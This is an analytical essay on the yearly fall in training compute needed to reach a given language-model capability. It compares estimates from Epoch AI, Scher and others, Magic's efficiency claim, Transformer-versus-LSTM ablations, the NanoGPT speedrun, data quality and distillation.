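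The estimate of k is 0.168, the average from comparisons within three families of Meta models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Whitfill and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for time horizons. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute requirement therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

This figure depends heavily on k, and k comes from only twelve models, four in each family. Llama and Llama 2 gave values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply rates of 5× and 4× a year. Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, which implies 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. They also tried several other ways of estimating the rate:

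| Method | k | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method, most capable models | 0.168 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Main method, models with the highest b | 0.168 | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Distilled models and the Qwen 2.5 family included | 0.163 | 5× | 2× to 40× |
| k from all models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date | about 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 40× |
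| Direct method | not needed | 10× | 2× to 400× |

The fourth and fifth rows show the difficulty most clearly. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a fit that leaves out release dates attributes improvements from better methods to compute. This makes k too high and the rate too low. Adding the release date lowers k to about 0.12, the value implied by the published results, and raises the rate from 2.7× to 20×. But compute and release date rise together so closely that the regression can't reliably separate their effects. Comparing models within one family avoids that problem but leaves very few models to compare.

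The direct method in the last row is close to Scher's but uses narrow bands of capability instead of minimum scores. Ho and colleagues put it in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Naively extrapolating from that month to a year gives an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million, times. Scher objected to their preference for the main method because it uses fewer models than the direct method. Both criticisms seem fair, since a single unusual model on a line can throw off the direct method, and a single unusual model family can throw off the main method by shifting k.

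The common scale also let Ho and colleagues test Shah's suspicion about benchmark tuning. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from recent tests that leading laboratories had publicly reported and once from recent tests they had not. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, a difference that could easily be chance. With k at 0.168, that gap corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. A one-off factor of two would not turn 3× a year into 16× over two years, although small models built to look efficient may be tuned harder than the average model in this test.

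The main method can also be used to estimate how much of frontier progress comes from better methods. If training compute had stayed fixed, they would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The best models actually improved by about 0.55 units a year, so better methods account for roughly half of the progress. Scher's lines measure only catch-up, so they can't be used for this estimate.

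### Ho's best guess, and whether progress sped up

Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho weighed these estimates and put the rate at about 10× a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. His 80% interval was 2× to 50×. As part of his case, he noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Comparing that gain with how scores rose with compute in OpenAI's earlier models gives a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

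The increase from 3× to 10× does not necessarily mean that research sped up, because the older figure leaves out post-training, which benchmark scores reflect. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training adds another 3× a year, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by 3× for pretraining gives 9×, which is close to Ho's guess, though he did not derive it this way. Early reasoning models also brought about a tenfold efficiency gain on two science and maths benchmarks. Reasoning training was new then, so part of the recent rate may come from a one-time gain.

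Some evidence suggests that progress accelerated. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units per year before April 2024 and by 0.69 per year afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. But in simulations without any acceleration, their procedure still detected one 38% of the time. Some of the faster growth could also have come from using more compute.

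About 10× a year seems the best central estimate of catch-up progress since 2023. Scher's 16× median is a little too high, for the reasons given above, and 3× is too low for models that go through modern post-training. At 10× a year, the compute requirement would halve every three and a half months, though the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from about two months to a year.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

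Scher offered to bet on his estimate. Shah declined, saying that settling a bet would take more time than the money was worth, and instead wrote his own version of Scher's forecast. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. It had an index score of 65.9, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They forecast the least compute that any model with a score of 65 would have used by 29 September 2026.

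| Forecaster | Central forecast | Saving over the year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 20× | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | about 13× | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ |

The forecasts are closer than one would expect from the preceding argument. Shah added that this target would probably overstate what he regards as catch-up progress, since benchmark tuning or longer reasoning can raise an index score.

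The deadline has passed, but nobody can grade the forecasts as written because Artificial Analysis has changed the index. The company designed version 4.0 to make high scores harder to reach, and the top models scored 50 or below, down from 73 on the previous version, VentureBeat reported. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three of the tests with harder versions, removed another and gave more weight to multi-step tasks that use tools. Small grading changes in August raised scores slightly, and the company had moved to version 4.2 by early September. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of language models, warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed as well as the models.

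Taken literally, a score of 65 is now far harder to reach than either forecaster intended. A model released in September 2025 passed 65 on the old scale. Eleven months later, after the August update, the leading model on the new scale was Claude Opus 5 with 63, according to Artificial Analysis.

The forecasters' question was how little compute it now takes to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek's next generation gives an upper limit. V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters per token and was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, so the usual formula gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In July DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash, which Artificial Analysis scored at 50, six points ahead of the much larger V4 Pro. V4 Pro was already a clear improvement on V3.2, so the updated V4 Flash almost certainly beats V3.2-Exp.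 But 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only a third less than the starting figure and lies above both forecasters' intervals, so either forecast can be right only if another model matched V3.2-Exp with less compute.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B is a candidate. It scored 52 in August, one point behind a newer version of V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026). But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen2.5, training would have taken up to 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To hit Scher's central forecast, Alibaba would have had to train on only about 1.2 trillion tokens.

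A fair comparison would score every model on the same fixed scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives that model a score of 144 on Epoch's own capabilities index, and about 100 of the 242 models Epoch tracks now score at least as high. It is harder to find a reliable training-compute figure for the smallest of them.

### Magic's fifty-fold claim

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, describes a training run that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP and cost about $0.5 million. Magic then spent about $4 million on a run about ten times larger and reported better results than any openly available base model.

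The numbers are consistent, allowing for rounding. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A fiftieth of that is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Magic describes its run as using around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, or roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The $0.5 million covers only the compute for that run, not the experiments Magic needed to find its methods.

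What Magic measured was prediction loss, in bits per byte of text. This is the same kind of quantity as perplexity, expressed so that models that split text into tokens differently can be compared. Magic scored the models on private program code, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to unpublished maths problems. It also searched its training data for overlapping passages and removed them. The saving varied a good deal with the material:

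| Held-out text | Saving against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Saving against Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 47× |
| Research papers | 45× | 35× |
| Maths solutions | 127× | 15× |

The compute saving against V4 Pro was 120× on research papers in computer science and 21× on those in mathematics. Magic deliberately gave less weight to topics such as local news and sport, so its advantage is likely to be smaller there. The results on the maths solutions also need some caution, because Magic had another company's model, Kimi K3, write the solutions and kept the ones with correct answers. A model that had seen similar machine-written text in training could predict them well without being better at maths.

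More efficient base models exist than the ones in the comparison. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as the older Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient. Magic's 31× saving over Kimi K2 on private code would shrink to roughly 12× and 9× against those two models. These figures are closer to the "more than 10×" in the announcement's title than to the fifty-fold figure, and they are probably a better guide to how far ahead of the leading developers Magic might be.

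All of this is Magic's own account. Magic had found faults in some of the public software for running the open models, and Fireworks, which runs AI models for customers, checked those models' scores with its own software. That check supports the open models' scores, but it did not cover Magic's own model or the amount of compute behind it, and no independent test of either appears to have been published since.

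If the claim holds, Magic matched a stronger model than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with almost exactly the compute Scher forecast. To meet the forecast, a base model that predicts text as well as V4 Pro's would still have to go through post-training and then score as well on tasks, which a low loss doesn't guarantee. The fifty-fold gap also shouldn't be read as a yearly rate, because most of it probably comes from differences between two companies' methods at about the same time, the same kind of difference that gave Scher 30,000× at level 45. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and Magic published in September, so a line between the two would show the requirement falling roughly 10,000× a year.

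## Where do the savings come from?

If compute requirements fell 10× a year, training became about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho of Epoch AI settled on the 10× rate in a post, but admitted there that the million-fold result looks fishy, because the two models have so much in common. Both are Transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. DeepSeek-V3 has many refinements, but it is hard to see how they could make training a million times more efficient.

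Developers can save compute by improving their methods or training data. Engineering that keeps chips working closer to capacity can also save money and time, but it doesn't reduce the number of FLOP, so it falls outside the efficiency gain defined earlier. Some widely quoted rates seem to include it.

### Retraining the old designs

The most direct way to measure a method's benefit is to train one network with it and another without it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the main changes in language models between 2012 and 2023. They started with the LSTM, the standard network for text before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer compares each token directly with earlier ones.

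They began with a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and undid later improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the savings were small:

| Improvement | Saving |
|---|---|
| Newer formula inside each artificial neuron (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Newer way to encode word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
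| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Better algorithm for adjusting the weights (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67× |
| Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments | under 1.05× |

Multiplying the savings measured separately for each change overstates the total. When the researchers undid four of the changes at once, the network needed 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times that the separate measurements predicted. For all the changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, they measured a saving of 7.9 times, against a predicted 21.7 times. Swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes, which they compare to a Model T engine running worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

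The experiments that measured a 7.9× saving didn't test everything. The same researchers used other people's work to estimate a saving of about 2× from mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only part of the network, possibly 1.68× from better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and up to 3× from better data. Together with the measured 7.9×, that makes about 80×. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000× for roughly the same period.

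### Savings that grow with the size of the run

The researchers then looked for the missing factor in larger runs. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size on web text, using between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP and tuning both with equal care. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. In the first version of the paper, it was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

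A steeper scaling law produces this pattern. Suppose the loss above its floor is k₁ × C^(−a) for the old method and k₂ × C^(−b) for the new one. An old-style run of C FLOP matches a new-style run of C/f FLOP, and setting the two losses equal gives

f = (k₁/k₂)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

If a and b are the same, the compute term drops out and the saving f is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the saving grows with the size of the run, which makes the new method a scale-dependent improvement. Between the two measurements above, compute rose 30-fold and the saving rose about fourfold, or about 2.6× for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the saving would reach about 14,000× at 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 21,400× at about that scale by fitting curves to all their runs and including the other improvements.

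Most methods showed no such growth. A modern Transformer kept roughly the same advantage over a 2017-style one at every size, and AdamW's family of algorithms kept its advantage over plain gradient descent. Besides the Transformer itself, the one scale-dependent change Gundlach and colleagues identified was how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into the network. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that network size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Following the old advice wastes little compute in small runs but more and more in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving from the two formulas by assuming that developers had followed one and then the other, though they acknowledge that nobody knows which one many of the older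 models followed.

The researchers have since revised the paper, extending the LSTM runs to larger networks:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's saving at the higher loss (5.3) | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Transformer's saving at the lower loss (4.4) | 26× | 29× |
| Transformer's saving at the scale of 2017 models | 91× | 77× |
| Total saving at the scale of 2023 models (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 6,930× | 3,360× |
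| Total saving per year, 2012–2023 | 2.23× | 2.1× |
| Share from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The 88% is the share of the logarithm of the total savings that comes from switching to Transformers and using text better. In the revised version, the switch to Transformers cuts training compute by a factor of 352, better use of text by 3.7, and everything else by about 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, and ln(352 × 3.7) / ln 3,360 is 0.88.

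When a method's advantage grows with scale, the yearly rate of improvement depends on the baseline. Suppose developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards. If the Transformer's lead over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, methods would appear to have improved by 39% a year for seven years when measured against the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of ever-larger Transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to an ordinary Transformer.

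The move to Transformers reduced the compute requirement once, and GPT-4 is already a Transformer, so a group waiting for GPT-4's abilities to require less compute gains nothing more from it. Some of the savings since then must be real, though, because later models have matched GPT-2, also a Transformer, with much less compute. The statistical method behind the 3× figure wouldn't necessarily show progress where there was none. Its sample contains many Transformers of different sizes and dates, so if the later ones were no better for their compute, a good fit should show no progress. But the later models in that sample also tend to be larger, which makes the effects of size and date hard to separate, as in the regression on benchmark scores.

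### Five orders of magnitude

The largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the largest with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷, so applying the result at 10²³ means extrapolating across five or six powers of ten. Small errors in the slope become very large over that distance. If the Transformer's saving grew 2.1× per tenfold increase in compute instead of 2.6×, the rough calculation above would give about 3,000× at 10²³ FLOP instead of 14,000×. The revision shows the same sensitivity, because the measured savings barely changed but the total at the 2023 scale fell by half. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity checks gave totals from 485× to 35,860×, and their widest range runs from 17× to 2.16 million×.

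They also had to choose settings for LSTMs, which almost nobody has trained at scale. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and LSTMs never had that attention. Plain gradient descent once looked hopeless for training Transformers until better settings closed much of the gap, and better settings could do the same for LSTMs.

The extrapolation can be partly checked at the scale of 2017 models, where it gives a saving of 77×. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 60× saving from the switch, and another group estimated 20–50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. These estimates support the first one or two powers of ten, but not the rest. The total is close to 22,000×, but that is weaker support than it seems because the 22,000× figure is itself so uncertain. It is reasonable to conclude that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, as other researchers have also found in speech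 recognition, but its size at 10²³ FLOP remains mostly a guess.

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago, which produced the 20–50× estimate, sorted improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help only in large runs (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). The team tested several on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale (a normalisation step, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing the comparisons between tokens) together saved 3.5×. FlashAttention saves chip time but not FLOP, so the 3.5× mixes savings in chip time with savings in FLOP. Multi-query attention, which reduces memory use, saved nothing in training.

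The team used only one size of model, so it could not observe savings growing with scale. It took the 10–50× figure for the Transformer from the literature, and its sorting also relied on which models had adopted each method. Josephson's view that large-run improvements account for perhaps 99% of historical savings is therefore based on much the same evidence as other published estimates.

Josephson concludes that if a method looks useless in a small run, only someone able to pay for a big one will discover that it works. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of top-end chips, far more than an independent researcher can get. Both points seem right,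 and together they suggest that discovery takes much less compute than a frontier run but more than most universities have.

### A contest to train a small model quickly

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, measures the effect of training methods separately from changes in scale and data. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. The rules fix the text and the number of active parameters (about 124 million, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2). The organisers publish the design and training log of each record.

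In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) used two AI programs to help estimate the training FLOP for each record in the contest. The FLOP required fell about 30-fold, mostly through changes to the network's design. This reduction explained almost all of the speedup, and everything else combined made training about 1.1× faster over the whole contest.

Gundlach spreads the 30-fold fall over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, because the first entry resembled a GPT-2 from 2019, and gets a rate of about 1.6× a year. If the period starts with the contest instead, the rate is more than 5× a year. Seven years is probably the better choice, since early contestants could use ideas published long before the contest, but some of the ideas were new, so the true rate could be higher than 1.6×.

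Gundlach's paper with his colleagues had implied a saving of 1.58× a year for models of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which he calls suspiciously close to the speedrun rate. Part of the match is coincidence. For 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, the paper predicts a 2.85× saving, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that some records depend on tricks that work only at one size or only for this benchmark. A larger track of the contest shows slightly smaller gains, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale.

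### Why GPT-2 became so cheap

OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to $50,000 on computing to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a model that matched it on a common benchmark for $672. Gundlach accounts for the difference as follows.

1. Hardware became about 10× cheaper per FLOP. In 2019 Google's TPU v3 offered 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour, and in 2024 an H100 offered 1,979 trillion for $3.44. The ratio is 11.
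2. Karpathy used about 3× fewer FLOP. GPT-2 was trained on about 100 billion tokens by his account, made up of perhaps ten passes through the same text. He needed fewer than 30 billion from a better collection, with no repetition.
3. Dividing $50,000 by 10 and by 3 gives about $1,670. The remaining factor of roughly 2 to 2.5 comes from using chips more fully and from other gains that don't reduce FLOP.

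The remainder is sensitive to the other two factors. OpenAI never published the number of passes, and other papers give 12, 20 or 100. Gundlach chose ten partly because 20 would leave a remainder below one, implying that chips had come to be used less efficiently. The hardware factor is also doubtful. Developers usually train in 16-bit arithmetic, for which an H100 peaks at about half the speed he used, so the hardware gain would be nearer 5× and the remainder between 4 and 5.

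By early 2026 the price had fallen much further. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites Karpathy's nanochat project, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is a 600-fold fall from $43,000 in seven years. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, offered a rough division of it:

| Source of the saving | Gundlach, 2019 to 2024 | Byrnes, 2019 to 2026 |
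|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 10× | 6× |
| Better learning methods | not separated | 5× |
| Better data and use of data | 3× | 8× |
| Engineering and other non-FLOP gains | about 2.25× | 2.5× |
| Total | about 70× | 600× |

Byrnes chose his factors to show that the total is plausible and did not measure them. But in both accounts, a large part of the savings comes from cheaper hardware, so neither the 70× nor the 600× measures the fall in the FLOP requirement. By Byrnes's figures, the requirement fell 5 × 8 = 40×, or 1.7× a year.

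### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that growth in compute doesn't explain, because most of them come from better training data. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages. They now train on heavily processed text, much of it written by AI models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Training on text written by a stronger model is a form of distillation. Developers also spend heavily on data. Ho notes that Surge AI, which sells training data, had over $1 billion in revenue.

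Millidge counts some recent changes as real algorithmic progress, such as DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention and Muon, an algorithm for adjusting weights that developers are beginning to use in place of AdamW. He thinks 2022 to 2024 was mostly a period of scaling up.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, offers similar evidence. It follows open model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and open text collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, to separate the effect of the recipes from that of the text. It attributes most of the progress to the text. OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. UltraFineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. But the study was small, and because its recipes start with GPT-2, it leaves out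 the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' account. The researchers call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

Gundlach and colleagues' 88% need not contradict Millidge, because they measured loss on ordinary web text and did not vary the data. Better data mainly improves performance on useful tasks and may barely change how well a model predicts an average web page. In other work they surveyed, one group claimed a 10× saving for its own text collection, but most common collections were within 3× of one another.

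Gundlach only partly agrees with Millidge. He estimates that better text, with the amount held fixed, has saved about 2 to 4× since GPT-2. He attributes the rest of the apparent data gain to using text better, by avoiding needless repetition and choosing the right amount for the model's size. OpenAI could have had much of that gain in 2019 without better text. He puts the two together at about 10×, which would raise the speedrun's total from 30× to 300×, or 2.2× a year.

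He measured this on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible ending to a short passage. Karpathy's text may simply suit that test. For specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Gundlach finds the data explanation more convincing.

Differences in training data may explain why an older model can need less compute than newer ones. A commenter on Byrnes's post plotted HellaSwag scores for three families of models and found that DeepMind's Gopher (2021) needed about a tenth of the compute of Pythia or Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023, to reach the same score. The commenter saw no single method that explained the gap. Byrnes pointed to DeepMind's 2.1 terabytes of books, against about 0.1 for the others, but neither could show that books were the cause. The gap illustrates Whitfill's objection that methods don't depend on the date alone.

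### Training after pretraining

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. They based this on results from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Gundlach and colleagues, like Shah, caution that such models cost far more to run.

Epoch AI also lists an older estimate that individual post-training techniques are usually worth 5× to 30×. These factors can't be multiplied together freely, for the same reason that the improvements in the ablation experiments couldn't be.

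SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. If so, OpenAI made a large gain without a new pretraining run. The gain still took compute, because SemiAnalysis also says that OpenAI was using more of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program rewards its successes.

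The contributions of methods and data are hard to separate. Millidge notes that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves, which gave the training something to reward. Better pretraining data made that possible, and the practice tasks would have been useless without reinforcement learning.

### Engineering, and what the headline rates mix together

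Byrnes argues that three estimates of efficiency gains are similar only by accident. Epoch AI estimated that training requirements halved every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about 4× a year. A study of prices found that running a model of a given quality became about 3× more efficient each year. Byrnes attributes the first figure mostly to scale dependence and the third mainly to distillation into smaller models. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning methods have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.

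Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure of 4× a year includes engineering. Over seven years, that rate would compound to about 16,000×, and Byrnes thinks Amodei's remarks imply at least 3,000× even if progress was slower at first. Engineering can't supply that much, because chips can't do more than 100% of their peak work. Engineering gains also tend to look larger than they are. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If engineers then bring it back to 60%, someone could call that a 1.5× improvement in methods. But the company is using its chips exactly as well as before, and the count of compute already includes the new chips.

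The first version of the post allowed up to 20× for engineering. The commenter who compared HellaSwag scores replied that public figures support about 2×, and listed the share of peak speed that developers had achieved:

| Training run | Chips | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
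| Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% |

The highest share is less than twice the lowest, with no clear upward trend, because larger systems lose more time moving data between chips.

Byrnes accepted the figures and rewrote that part. He now says that someone who keeps the same chips and model might gain 20× over a careless first attempt, or about 3× once the easy fixes are done. He says a company that keeps changing its hardware would show almost no gain from year to year. GPT-2 may have been an early careless attempt. A week on 32 TPU v3 devices could supply about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁰. OpenAI would then have used about 11% of its chips' peak, leaving far more room for engineering improvements than any run in the table.

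The commenter also objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six of more than forty innovations, and that Muon alone gives a saving of about 2×. One of the paper's authors replied that Muon and other recent methods fell outside the period they set out to explain. Byrnes raised his allowance for untested methods but kept the total below 10×. He says he has never trained a language model, and he has no estimate of the savings from methods that let models handle long documents, which could be large.

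## Do the savings depend on an expensive model having been trained first?

To some extent they do. A developer who wants to match an existing model can train on that model's answers, which takes far less compute than learning the same abilities from ordinary text. Published training-compute figures count only the new model's own run, so a measured fall in the requirement can depend partly on compute that someone else used to train the earlier model.

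### Learning from another model's outputs

Ordinary pretraining gives a model one correct token at a time. Distillation, in the sense that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the word in 2015, uses a larger "teacher" model to give a smaller "student" more to learn from. After "She poured herself a cup of", a web page supplies one word, perhaps "tea". The teacher supplies a probability for every token it knows, perhaps 55% for "tea", 35% for "coffee" and very little for "gravel". The student's penalty at each step is

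loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w),

where the sum runs over every possible next token w, p(w) is the teacher's probability and q(w) is the student's. Ordinary training is the special case in which p is 1 for the word on the page and 0 for everything else.

Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models, because companies sell the answers and keep the full probabilities to themselves. They use synthetic data instead, which means text that a model wrote. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, throws out the bad answers, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. Most people now call this distillation too, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

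DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT. According to Epoch AI, it had 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% of BERT's training compute. But a developer starting from scratch would have had to train BERT first, using about 103% of BERT's compute in total to get a slightly weaker model.

Leaving out the teacher's compute is reasonable for some purposes, because that compute is already spent and doesn't grow when another developer trains another student. Training BERT and ten students at 3% each would take 130% of BERT's compute, or 13% per student. But the 3% figure is misleading as an estimate of the compute needed to train the first model with a given capability.

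A more recent case involves DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had R1 write out solutions to problems and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that the training data contained 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on this data once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train R1.

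The student models had already been through expensive pretraining, though. The last column below assumes that Alibaba pretrained every size of Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school pupils.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 4 × 10²⁴ |
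| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 8 × 10²³ |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 1.6 × 10²³ |

The largest student took nearly as much compute as its teacher once pretraining is included. The 7-billion-parameter student took about a fifth as much and kept 95% of R1's score on MATH, but only 69% on GPQA. The smallest student scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

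Ho compared distilled students with models that had to reach the same scores without a teacher. The students needed at least hundreds of times less pretraining compute on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA. So large a difference made him suspicious, and he looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall. Ho tentatively concluded that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities, and he would be surprised if a student a hundred times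 smaller could keep them all.

### Whether to count the students

Ho, Denain and colleagues, who put 38 benchmarks on one scale, left distilled models out of their main estimate where they could identify them. They wanted to relate a model's capability to the compute of its own final training run, which doesn't include the compute used to train a teacher model. They acknowledged that developers often don't disclose whether they used a teacher. Scher included distilled models. He considered it unprincipled to remove them, because later developers will by default use existing models to write training data or help with research.

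The trend without students measures how fast methods improve for a developer who has no better model to learn from, such as a company trying to build the best model in the world. Including students measures how fast a developer with access to better models can match those models. Suppose that better methods cut the requirement 4× a year and a teacher saves a further 3×. The first model to reach some capability has no teacher and the next ones do, so after a year the requirement is 12 times lower. The teacher's 3× comes only once, so after two years the requirement is 48 times lower, or about 7× a year, and the yearly rate gets closer to 4× as the period gets longer. Scher's lines for the higher scores cover less than a year, so a one-time saving like this could have raised their yearly rates a good deal.

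The available data aren't enough to settle how much the savings depend on an expensive model having been trained first. Adding distilled models back barely changed Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate, but their "undistilled" group probably contains distilled models that nobody has identified. Even leading models may have been distilled from others. Anson Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5.

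Scher's rate also assumes access to good teacher models, which developers can lose. He gave the example of Anthropic reportedly cutting off OpenAI's employees from its Claude models. His choice is still the better one for estimating who else will soon be able to train a model as good as today's best, because most developers who are catching up do have that access.

### Matching a model and passing it

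Epoch AI notes that the idea of effective compute breaks down for distillation. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, a student model distilled from the result might match it with a tenth of that compute. But training a student with the full 10²⁵ FLOP wouldn't produce the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP model, because no teacher exists at that level. Distillation therefore lowers the barrier for developers who are catching up, but helps the leading developer little.

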